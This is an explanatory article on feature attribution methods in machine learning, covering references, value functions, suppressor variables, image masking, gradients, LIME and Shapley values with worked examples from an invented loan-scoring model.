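# Feature attribution: explaining which inputs drive a model's prediction, and using the answer to justify decisions, find counterfactuals and detect spurious cues

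## What feature attribution asks and what it answers

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. Each method gives every feature of the input (a column in a loan application, a region of a photograph, a word in an email) a number for how much that feature moved the prediction. These methods are the predominant approach in explainable AI, as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues note in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024). People use the numbers to justify a decision, to look for a change that would have led to a different one, and to check whether a model relies on something it should ignore, such as the background of a picture.

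### Scores, references and completeness

For feature attribution, a trained model is a function $f$ that takes a list of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns one number, such as a credit score or the probability of a tumour. The question is how much each feature of a particular input moved the output, and compared with what.

The question of which features drove a prediction has no answer without a second input for comparison. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) include this comparison in their definition of attribution, arguing that people who blame a cause have in mind a case where the cause was absent. An attribution of the prediction at $x$, relative to a second input $x'$ called the reference, or baseline, is a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$. Each $a_i$ is the attribution score of feature $i$, meaning its contribution to $f(x)$,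 and can be positive or negative.

Most methods also aim at completeness, the property that the scores add up to the prediction minus the output at the reference:

$$a_1 + \dots + a_n = f(x) - f(x')$$

In their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Sarpong and Commey treat this equation as the closest thing the methods have to a shared goal. It matters most when the model's numerical output itself has consequences, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' example of a model that estimates insurance premiums from people's credit features, rather than one that only has to pick the top label for an image. But completeness is a weak requirement because it fixes only the total, not how it is divided among the features. A method that assigned the whole difference to one arbitrary feature would satisfy it.

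### A loan model, worked in full

Suppose a bank scores its applicants with this (invented) model, with money in thousands:

$$\text{score} = 400 + 4 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{debt} - 40 \times \text{missed payments}$$

The bank approves anyone who scores at least 500. An applicant has an income of 45, a debt of 35 and two missed payments. Her score is 400 + 180 − 105 − 80 = 395, so the bank turns her down. The reference applicant has an income of 60, a debt of 20 and no missed payments, and scores 580.

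| Feature | Applicant | Reference | Difference | Points per unit | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 45 | 60 | −15 | +4 | −60 |
| Debt | 35 | 20 | +15 | −3 | −45 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0 | +2 | −40 | −80 |
| Total | | | | | −185 |

The total is 395 − 580, so completeness holds. Each score is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives the same formula for linear models with independent features, using each feature's average as the reference.

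Income adds 180 points to the model's sum, yet its attribution score is −60. Both numbers are right because an income of 45 raises the sum compared with no income and lowers it compared with an income of 60. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, practitioners regularly debug linear models by multiplying each weight by the raw value. This implicitly uses a reference applicant with zeros in every column.

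The arithmetic is this easy because the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each involve one feature. Raising the debt from 20 to 35 lowers the prediction by 45 points whatever the income is. If we change the reference applicant's features one at a time until they match the real applicant's, all six possible orders give the same three scores.

This no longer holds when a function multiplies its inputs. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, an example from Sarpong and Commey, with the input (1, 1) and the reference (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1. If $x_1$ changes first, the output stays at 0, since 1 × 0 is 0, and $x_2$ then accounts for the whole rise. In the other order, $x_1$ accounts for all of it. Two of the best-known methods would give each feature one half, but that division comes from a rule that the method adds, not from the function itself. Lundberg and Lee point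 out that the order can matter even in a linear model if the features depend on one another, because learning one value then changes what to expect of the others. Neural networks and tree ensembles generally multiply, threshold and combine their inputs, so attributing their predictions requires some such rule.

### Use, information and cause

Readers of attribution scores tend to run three questions together:

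- Did the model use this feature?
- Is the feature informative about the label, meaning the outcome that the model learned to predict?
- Does the feature cause that outcome in the world?

The attribution scores in the loan example show only how the model uses each feature. Missed payments took 80 points off this applicant's score, and would have done so even if the bank had made up the weight and missed payments had nothing to do with default. For an additive model, attribution scores describe this use exactly. For other models, they are less reliable. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs regression models for which the scores from SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, are misleading about which features matter.

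A model can use a feature that on its own carries no information about the label, which statisticians call a suppressor. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes the simplest case. One feature is signal plus noise, the other is the noise alone, and the label depends only on the signal. The obvious model recovers the signal by subtracting the second feature from the first. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the features are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. The attribution scores against a reference of (0, 0) are +4 and −3, so the noise feature gets a large score even though it is uninformative on its own.

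Suppressors can arise in practice. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is correlated with blood pressure but not with age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model has to correct for age. If the normal reading were 120 at thirty and 140 at seventy, a reading of 145 would be 25 too high for a thirty-year-old but only 5 too high for a seventy-year-old. Age therefore gets a non-zero score because the model needs it to interpret the reading. A doctor who concludes that age is a risk factor for the disease is wrong, even though the model and the arithmetic are correct. The same paper lists the methods known to give suppressors non-zero scores, which include nearly all those in common use, among them gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations. For methods of SHAP's type, the result can depend on how the method treats absent features.

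Haufe and colleagues want a method to give a non-zero attribution score only to features that have a statistical association with the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already argued that a feature should have such an association before it is called important. Whether to accept this requirement depends on who wants the explanation. If a bank's model lowers an applicant's credit score because of age, a method that gives age an attribution score of zero misdescribes the model to that applicant, even if age has no association with the label. The requirement matters when someone uses attribution scores to make claims about patients or borrowers, as people often do.

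Conversely, a feature that the model never sees can get credit. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model on 25,535 participants in an American health survey to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The researchers then computed two variants of the same kind of score, which differ in the value function, the rule that sets the model's output when only some features count as present. One variant breaks the statistical links between features, and it gave body mass index a score of zero. The other keeps those links and gave body mass index a share of the credit, because it is correlated with features the model did use. This second variant can help someone check whether a model relies on proxies for a sensitive attribute that its makers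 removed.

Chen and colleagues conclude that neither variant is right in general, because a loan applicant wants scores that are true to the model, while a biologist wants scores that are true to the data. For a logistic regression on loans from the LendingClub platform, they ranked each applicant's features by score and reset the top ones to the average, one after another. Using the ranking from the variant that breaks the links reduced the predicted risk of default far more. This is a weaker test than it looks, because in a linear model that variant ranks features by almost exactly the quantity that the resetting measures. They also took gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, so that the right answer was known. Here the variant that keeps the links recovered more of the 40. Even this variant does not cleanly separate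 informative features from the rest, since it too appears on Haufe and colleagues' list of methods that credit suppressors.

Feature attribution is even further from identifying what causes the outcome itself. A genetic condition may affect behaviour, and a model may predict the condition accurately from that behaviour. Haufe and colleagues observe that treating the behaviour would change the model's output but not the condition. Similarly, the loan model determines how paying off a debt changes the applicant's score, but the effect on her chance of repaying the loan depends on her circumstances.

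Sarpong and Commey collect causal misreadings from published applied papers. One is the claim that raising a feature by one unit changes the prediction by the feature's score. This is false for the loan model, where one more unit of income adds 4 points but the score for income is −60. Some researchers try to account for causes directly. *Causal SHAP* (2025) uses one algorithm to infer from the data which features influence which, and another to estimate how strongly, then adjusts the scores accordingly. Its scores can be no better than the inferred causal graph, and observational data are generally not enough to identify that graph.

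### One prediction, a whole model, and other kinds of explanation

The loan model uses the same weights for everybody, but the attribution scores are specific to one applicant. Someone with a clean record would get a score of 0 for missed payments against the same reference, although missed payments weigh heavily in the model. A global attribution method gives each feature a single value for the model's overall behaviour, while a local method gives it a value for one output. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) relate this difference to two kinds of trust. A doctor may need to trust one diagnosis enough to act on it, and a hospital has to trust the model enough to install it. A faithful explanation of one prediction is not enough to establish trust in the model, because a feature can matter for this input and hardly any others. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore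 show users explanations for a chosen set of representative inputs, and Chen and colleagues ranked genes by the average size of their scores over many samples.

Attribution is also just one kind of explanation. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists others, including counterfactuals, exemplars (similar cases from the data) and surrogate models (simpler models that imitate the original). These might supply much that a list of scores leaves out. For example, a reader couldn't work out from the scores −60, −45 and −80 that the bank's threshold is 500, or how the model would treat a different applicant.

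In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Researchers later applied it to models by treating the features as players and the model's output as the payoff. Štrumbelj and Kononenko explained individual classifications this way before the idea became popular. Baehrens and colleagues in 2010 and Simonyan and colleagues in 2013 instead used gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes as each input changes. Drawn over an image, these scores form a heatmap, or saliency map. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated one around a single input. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee brought six existing methods under one scheme and proposed SHAP, which is based on Shapley's rule. The same year, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path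 from the reference to the input. Both groups argued that their method is the only one that satisfies a few reasonable conditions. The original argument for Integrated Gradients had gaps. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that counterexamples to it had appeared, and supplies new sets of conditions that do single out the method.

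### Three uses and what they demand

Scores used to give a person reasons for a decision must be faithful, meaning that they match what the model does when its inputs change. They must also be measured against a reference that the bank can name and defend, since "−80 for missed payments" means little to an applicant who does not know whom the bank compared her with. Missed payments do not have to cause default for the bank to give them as a reason.

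The attribution scores divide up the 185-point gap between the applicant and the reference. They do not show which changes would have gained her the 105 points she needed for approval. Finding those changes requires the model's output at other inputs and some idea of which inputs a person can change. If the advice is also meant to make her a safer borrower, and not just raise her score, it must draw on what causes borrowers to default.

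Attribution's most famous successes are in finding spurious cues, features that go with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME then showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Finding spurious cues is the most demanding of the three uses. It requires a claim about the model's general behaviour, which one prediction cannot support, and knowledge of the data, because the feature with the high score may be a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues mention lighting and weather as possible suppressors in photographs. If the sky behind an aeroplane gets a high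 score, the classifier might be using blue sky as evidence of an aeroplane or using the sky's brightness to correct for the light on the fuselage, and the heatmap could look the same either way.

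## Choosing the output, the features and the comparison

The arithmetic for the loan applicant was short because the example specified which output to explain (the credit score), which features to attribute it to (three columns) and whom to compare her with. Anyone who explains a real model has to make these choices first, and each can change which feature ranks highest, even though the model and the input stay the same.

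### The output

The bank could explain its decision instead of the credit score. The output is then 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and the reference applicant is still the one who scores 580. The bank still approves her after any one of her features is changed to the real applicant's value, since even two missed payments only lower her score to 500. It refuses her once any second feature is changed. Each feature is changed second in two of the six possible orders, so a method that averages over the orders gives each one an attribution of −1/3. The three features therefore count equally towards the refusal, even though missed payments lower the credit score the most.

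A classifier with several classes offers more options. It computes a raw score $z_c$, or logit, for each class $c$, and usually turns these into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph raw scores of 6 for husky, 5 for wolf and 1 for cat, and hiding the animal's fur changes these to 3, 2 and 1.

| Output to explain | Fur visible | Fur hidden | Effect of the fur |
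|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score for husky | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| Probability of husky | 0.73 | 0.67 | +0.06 |
| Raw score for husky minus raw score for wolf | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The fur is equally strong evidence for a husky and a wolf. Someone who wants to know why the classifier chose husky rather than wolf should therefore explain the difference between the two raw scores, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The probability of one class depends on the raw scores of all the classes, so a feature can raise it by lowering another class's score. Near 0 and 1, the probability also changes little as the raw score changes. If the only other class has a raw score of 0, raising a class's raw score from 5 to 10 increases its probability only from 0.993 to 0.99995.

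When the classifier is wrong, the choice of which class to explain also matters. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, explain the correct class if the model gives it a probability above 0.05, and the model's top class otherwise. For a misclassified image whose correct class has a probability of 0.10, the scores therefore show what supported the correct class rather than what led to the mistake.

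### The features

If the bank treats income and debt as one feature, "finances", the score for finances against the first reference is −60 − 45 = −105, exactly the sum of the two scores because the loan model is additive. Finances then replace missed payments, at −80, as the first reason, even though nothing about the applicant has changed.

For most models, grouping features also changes the total credit that the parts receive. Suppose two patches of a photograph each show enough of a dog's face for a classifier to recognise it. Hiding only one barely changes the prediction, but hiding both changes it a lot. A method that removes one patch at a time therefore scores each patch near zero, while a method that removes the whole face gives it a high score. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) remove one patch at a time.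 They study vision transformers, which process an image as square patches, or tokens. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels but only 196 tokens.

Researchers can also compute scores for pixels and add them up over regions, but large regions tend to get large totals. XRAI, a method that Sarpong and Commey describe, corrects this by dividing each region's total by its area. Each pixel usually has three colour channels, each with its own score. If these scores are +2, −2 and 0, they sum to 0 but their absolute values sum to 4, so the pixel can look irrelevant on one heatmap and important on another.

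Language models split text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Scoring "not" and "good" separately can hide the classifier's response to the phrase "not good", and a word split into three fragments gets three scores that the reader must find a way to combine. Sarpong and Commey warn that scores for pixels, regions, tokens and words are not comparable unless the researcher states how the smaller units map onto the larger ones.

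### The reference

Suppose the bank now compares the applicant with someone who only just gets a loan and has an income of 50, a debt of 20 and one missed payment. This reference applicant scores 400 + 200 − 60 − 40 = 500. The attribution scores become −20 for income, −45 for debt and −40 for missed payments, so debt replaces missed payments as the first reason.

Both answers are correct for their own comparison. The original scores explain why the applicant is 185 points below someone with a higher income, less debt and a clean record. The new ones explain why she is 105 points below a borderline approval. The threshold may seem the natural comparison for someone whom the bank has refused, but it does not pin down the reference, because many different people score exactly 500:

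| Reference applicant: income, debt, missed payments | Reference score | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 20, 0 | 580 | −60 | −45 | −80 | −185 |
| 50, 20, 1 | 500 | −20 | −45 | −40 | −105 |
| 60, 20, 2 | 500 | −60 | −45 | 0 | −105 |
| 40, 20, 0 | 500 | +20 | −45 | −80 | −105 |

Income is the main reason for the refusal in the third row, but it counts in the applicant's favour in the fourth. A bank that chose the reference after seeing the scores could give almost any reason it liked, so it should choose the reference in advance, subject to the legal rules on lenders' explanations.

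Many methods use a whole population as the reference and compare the prediction with the average output, so a feature's score depends on how unusual its value is. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, discuss a model that adds two independent features, each either 1 or 2. If 90% of people have a 2 on the first feature and 10% have a 2 on the second, the averages are 1.9 and 1.1, and the input (2, 2) gets scores of 0.1 and 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi had objected to such unequal scores because the model treats the two features identically. Janzing and colleagues reply that the scores are meant to explain why the output differs from its average, and the second feature contributes more to that difference because its value is further from its own average.

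Using a single reference point can also make the scores depend on irrelevant behaviour of the model. Murphy and Shrestha showed this with Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight line from the reference point to the input. They explained an artificial function at the point (1, 1) while moving a bump in the function around a circle centred on the origin. The scores changed substantially when the bump crossed the line, although the bump was always far from (1, 1). Their own method, Reveal-IG, starts from a broad distribution of inputs and gradually narrows it around the input being explained. This weakened the effect but did not remove it.

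### Absent features in correlated data

Many methods need a value function to share out the difference between a prediction and the population's average. The two main candidates are those that Chen and colleagues compared. Let $S$ be the set of present features, which keep their actual values $x_S$, and let $\bar S$ be the rest. The marginal value function draws the absent features from the population without regard to the present ones:

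$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

The conditional value function averages only over cases that share the present values:

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

Many papers call the marginal rule interventional and the conditional rule observational. The two give the same result if the features are independent. Using a single reference applicant is the marginal rule with a population of one.

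The difference is clearest when one feature is an exact copy of another, as in an example by Janzing and colleagues. Their model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ ignores $x_2$, but $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data. Both features have a mean of 0, and both are 10 for the input being explained.

| Features present | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 10 | 10 |
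| $x_2$ only | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

Under the marginal rule, adding $x_2$ never changes the value, so $x_1$ scores 10 and $x_2$ scores 0. Under the conditional rule, whichever feature comes first raises the value from 0 to 10, because each feature determines the other. Averaging over the two orders gives each a score of 5.

Janzing and colleagues consider the 5 for $x_2$ a mistake, because changing $x_2$ cannot affect the output. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers entered into the program. Changing one of those numbers leaves the others unchanged, however strongly the attributes are associated in the population. The absent features should therefore be drawn from their unconditional joint distribution, which is the marginal rule. This argument assumes only that a program's inputs cause its output, so it requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world.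 Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional rule and used the marginal rule as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that SHAP should have been defined with the marginal rule, and they wanted to stop others from "improving" the approximation.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a "catch-22". The marginal rule evaluates the model on inputs that cannot occur. If a bank's model used income, debt and the ratio of debt to income, the rule would combine the applicant's income of 45 and debt of 35 with another person's ratio of 0.1. The model has learned nothing about such combinations, but its output for them affects the scores. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real data but behave differently on the artificial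 inputs, so that the explanations look fair.

The conditional rule avoids impossible inputs, but it requires the distribution of the absent features for every possible set of present ones. With 14 columns, there are 16,384 sets. Even for a linear model with normally distributed features, Chen and colleagues needed six hours on a laptop to compute an approximation. When the distributions are unknown, they have to be estimated with a second model, which has its own errors. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, a 2026 paper, uses large pretrained models for this estimation.

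The conditional scores also depend on which columns count as features, even when an added column carries no new information. For example, if a model multiplies two independent features A and B, both with a mean of 0 and both equal to 1 for this input, each gets a score of 1/2. Adding C, an exact copy of B, raises A's score to 2/3, because A completes the product whenever it comes after B or C, which happens in two thirds of the orders. B and C get 1/6 each, or 1/3 together, compared with 1/2 for B alone. Kumar and colleagues derive the general formula and apply it to audits. If B is a sensitive attribute and C is an innocuous column that matches it perfectly, auditors who include C will report different scores from those who leave it out, for effectively the same model.

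Frye and colleagues propose using causal knowledge by counting only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$ in the copy example, only the order with $x_1$ first remains, and the scores are 10 and 0. If $x_2$ is the cause, they are 0 and 10. This removes the problem of redundant copies, but the scores now depend heavily on what the researcher knows, or assumes, about causes. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes another solution, which replaces the conditional average with a different projection that accounts for the dependence between features.

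Chen and colleagues' distinction between scores that are true to the model and scores that are true to the data resolves much of the dispute. Someone who has to justify or debug a particular model should use the marginal rule, since in the copy example the conditional rule would give credit to a column the model doesn't use. The biologist wants both a gene and its near-duplicate on the list. The conditional rule lists both, but the marginal rule can too if the model is different. In the simulated drug-response data, the marginal rule recovered more of the relevant genes when Chen and colleagues replaced their sparse linear model with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features and took seconds to fit.

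The conditional rule also suits the search for proxies of protected attributes, as the body mass index example suggested. But if a bank has removed ethnicity from its model and kept postcode, a large conditional score for ethnicity does not prove discrimination, because an attribute can get credit through its correlation with any feature the model uses, including ones a lender may legitimately consider. Chen and colleagues concede that ordinary correlation analysis can find proxies too. TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for models built from decision trees, can estimate conditional averages from the training cases that reach each branch, but Kumar and colleagues note that this option cannot give credit to a column outside the model, because the trees contain no information about it. Auditors may want both sets of scores, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026)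 compares them on four prediction tasks with US census data.

Researchers still disagree about which rule is standard. The 2026 paper on tabular foundation models describes the conditional rule as standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal rule by default and that the question is not settled. The term "SHAP values" is therefore ambiguous unless the rule is named.

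### Absent regions in images

Most methods that need a prediction for a photograph without some region have to fill that region with something else, because deleting part of a photograph is harder than deleting a word from a sentence.

Black is the simplest reference, but methods that multiply by the difference between input and reference give a score of zero to every pixel that is already black. The fur of a black cat therefore gets no credit, however much the classifier relies on it. Sarpong and Commey consider black almost always wrong for images and recommend a blurred or average image. These have problems too. The average of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a uniform grey, which is unlike any photograph. Blurring preserves broad areas of colour, so a classifier that relies on blue sky may barely react when the sky is blurred. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels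 and colleagues in which switching from a zero reference to an average one could reverse the sign of most features' scores.

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the gap with something plausible. It is the closest of these options to the conditional rule, since the filling depends on what remains visible. However, this can restore the object that was removed. If rails and a platform are still visible, the model may paint the missing train back in. Inpainting also adds another model whose behaviour someone has to check.

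Whatever replaces the removed part of an input, the classifier may react to the replacement and not to the loss of what was there. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this missingness bias. They blacked out 16 × 16-pixel squares of ImageNet photographs and gave the results to ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides filters across the image and so cannot skip part of it. For a picture of a flatworm, the network predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black. Across many images, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze and carton. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were removed first, and they had largely lost any connection with the image's content once a quarter of it was black.

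Explanations that depend on such predictions have the same problem. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different replacement colours, and the most important regions under one colour matched those under another barely better than randomly chosen regions would. They also blacked out the top-ranked regions and measured how fast the prediction changed. LIME's explanation of the network did no better on this test than an explanation of a different network or randomly chosen regions. The test cannot be used to separate good explanations from worthless ones when black squares alone are enough to change the prediction.

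Vision transformers avoid the need for replacement because they accept an incomplete set of tokens. Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens for the unwanted regions from ViT-S, a small vision transformer. The model usually kept its original prediction even without large parts of the image, and when the prediction changed, the new class was generally related to the old one. With tokens dropped, LIME's explanation of this network beat the alternatives. Kang and colleagues drop tokens for the same reason when they look for spurious cues. Convolutional networks can't drop tokens, so Jain and colleagues reduced the bias in those networks by randomly blacking out half the squares during training. This helps a developer who can plan ahead, but retraining a network already in service produces a different model.

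Dropping a region also shows only what the classifier predicts without it. For example, dropping the grass behind a cow doesn't show what the classifier would predict with sand there instead.

### What to report

In July 2026 Sarpong and Commey organised these decisions into five specification choices: the value function, the reference, the path, the perturbation distribution and the conservation rule. The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs a method such as LIME tries out. The conservation rule states which quantity must keep the same total as some methods pass credit backwards through a network's layers. No single method needs all five. The output and the features are not among them, but open the ten-item checklist that the survey proposes for studies that report attribution scores:

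| Item | What a study should state |
|---|---|
| R1 | The model, its training data and the exact output explained |
| R2 | What counts as a feature, any grouping, and any processing before display |
| R3 | The reference, or the population that supplies references |
| R4 | The value function or perturbation distribution |
| R5 | The path, or the way of sampling sets of features |
| R6 | Which formal conditions the method satisfies and which it does not |
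| R7 | The size of the approximation, the random seeds and the uncertainty |
| R8 | Whether the scores change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised |
| R9 | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability |
| R10 | The known failures that could affect this case |

The checklist is a proposal that no professional body has adopted, but researchers can already use it to tell when two explanations really conflict. Sarpong and Commey advise them to confirm that both explanations use the same output and features, then to compare value functions and references, and then to measure the approximation error. Researchers should report that two methods disagree only if all of these match.

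One of their sample reports is for a credit model built from decision trees. The output is the probability of default, the features are 14 columns, and the comparison uses the marginal rule with 1,000 references drawn from the training data. Under R10, the report notes that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, and warns that the marginal rule understates their joint effect. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* warns of the opposite, that the marginal rule inflates the importance of correlated features. Neither warning holds in general, because the error depends on the model's output for combinations of feature values that no real applicant could have.

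The sample report would let another researcher reproduce the scores, but it doesn't explain why a refused applicant is compared with a random draw from the training data, which may include people who defaulted. A bank could complete all ten items and still not answer the applicant's question.

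## Computing the scores

Two people can agree on the output, the features and the reference and still get different attribution scores, because the methods use different information about the model. A function small enough to work through by hand shows how large the differences can be:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 \, x_2$$

The input is (2, 3), where the output is 12. The reference is (0, 0), where the output is 0.

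| Method | Information it uses | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Slopes at (2, 3) | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Removing one feature at a time | Outputs at (2, 3), (0, 3) and (2, 0) | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| LIME-style fit with equal weights | Outputs at those three points and (0, 0) | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Shapley values | The same four outputs | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated Gradients | Slopes all along the line from (0, 0) to (2, 3) | 8 | 4 | 12 |

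Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and Grad-CAM only work on networks with layers, so they need examples of their own.

### Gradients

The gradient of a function lists its partial derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes on its own. Here $\partial f/\partial x_1 = 2x_1x_2$ and $\partial f/\partial x_2 = x_1^2$, so the gradient at (2, 3) is (12, 4). For a neural network, one forward and one backward pass give the derivatives for all the inputs at once, even for an image with 50,000 pixels. Saliency maps often show only the absolute values of these derivatives.

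A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, but attribution is about the whole distance between the reference and the input. Gradient × input tries to cover that distance by multiplication:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

This gives 2 × 12 = 24 and 3 × 4 = 12. If the reference isn't zero, $x_i - x'_i$ replaces the first $x_i$. The formula is exact for a linear model, whose slopes are the same everywhere, and it produced the loan applicant's scores. For $x_1^2x_2$ the scores add up to 36, three times the real change, because the method applies the slopes at (2, 3) to the whole distance from the reference, and the slopes are steeper there than anywhere else on that line.

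The method can also miss a feature altogether, a problem called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The slope at $x = 2$ is 0, so $x$ gets a score of 0 even though it produced the entire change in the output.

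In deep networks the gradient also fluctuates sharply between similar inputs, which makes heatmaps look noisy. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. Sarpong and Commey point out that this average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model if the signs are kept. Averaging absolute values, which is common, does not give the gradient of any such smoothed model.

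### Removing one feature at a time

The most direct approach is to replace one feature with its reference value and measure how far the output falls:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x'_i \text{ in place of } x_i)$$

In the example, $f(2,3) - f(0,3) = 12$ and $f(2,3) - f(2,0) = 12$. Each feature gets credit for the whole output because the product is zero when either feature is zero, so the scores add up to twice the real change. Redundant features, such as the two patches of the dog's face, get too little credit, and both score near zero.

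These scores correctly measure what happens when one feature alone is removed, but they don't divide the prediction among the features. For images, the method is usually called occlusion. A patch slides across the picture, and the heatmap shows how much the output drops at each position.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes many features at once, in random combinations, and fits a linear model to the results. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues describe, it goes as follows:

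1. Split the input into parts that can be on or off, such as the words of a document or the regions of an image.
2. Draw random masks. Each mask keeps a random number of parts, chosen at random, and switches off the rest.
3. Run the model on every masked input.
4. Give each masked input $z$ a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the original: $\pi(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$.
5. Fit a linear model $g$ by weighted least squares, using at most $K$ parts so that a person can read the result.

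The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2, \qquad g(z) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i m_i$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. The weights $w_i$ are the attribution scores. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the $K$ parts with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then refit the weights of the chosen parts.

Two features have four possible masks. The function returns 12 when both features are on and 0 for the other three. If all four masks count equally, the best linear fit has weights of 6 and 6 and an intercept of −3. It predicts 9 instead of 12 for the full input, 3 instead of 0 when one feature is on, and −3 instead of 0 when both are off. No linear function can match all four outputs, because the features have an effect only in combination.

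Real LIME gives more weight to masks that are close to the full input, and this changes the scores:

| Weight of the mask with both on, one on, none on | Score for each feature | Intercept | Prediction for the full input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 6 | −3 | 9 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 8 | −5.3 | 10.7 |
| 1, 0.01, 0.0001 | 11.9 | −11.8 | 12.0 |

As the fit becomes more local, the scores approach 12 and 12, the values obtained by removing one feature at a time. The width $\sigma$, which controls how fast the weights fall, is therefore part of the definition of a LIME score, and scores reported without it are ambiguous.

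Ribeiro and colleagues name two further limits. On/off parts cannot express every reason for a prediction: if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", switching regions off won't reveal that the label came from the tone of the whole picture. A linear fit may be poor even close to the input, but its error on the sampled masks is easy to calculate, and users can ask for it along with the scores.

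### Shapley values

A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which the features could arrive. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ the value function, meaning the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. Then

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before $i$. With three features, for example, $i$ comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third. Each of the other two features is the only one before $i$ in a sixth of the orders.

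The example has two orders. If $x_1$ arrives first, it adds nothing, and $x_2$ then adds 12. In the other order, the roles swap. Each feature's average contribution is therefore 6. Removing one feature at a time counts only the case where that feature arrives last, so it gives 12 for each.

The equal-weight LIME fit also gives 6 and 6, but only because there are two features. For $f = x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) with a reference of zeros, each Shapley value is 1/3, because a feature changes the output only when it is added last, which happens in a third of the orderings. The equal-weight fit gives each feature 1/4, because the other two are both on in a quarter of the masks, so the scores add up to only 3/4 of the output.

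Computing the scores exactly requires the value of every set of features, and $n$ features have $2^n$ sets. That is about a million sets for 20 features and a billion for 30, so most software approximates the scores.

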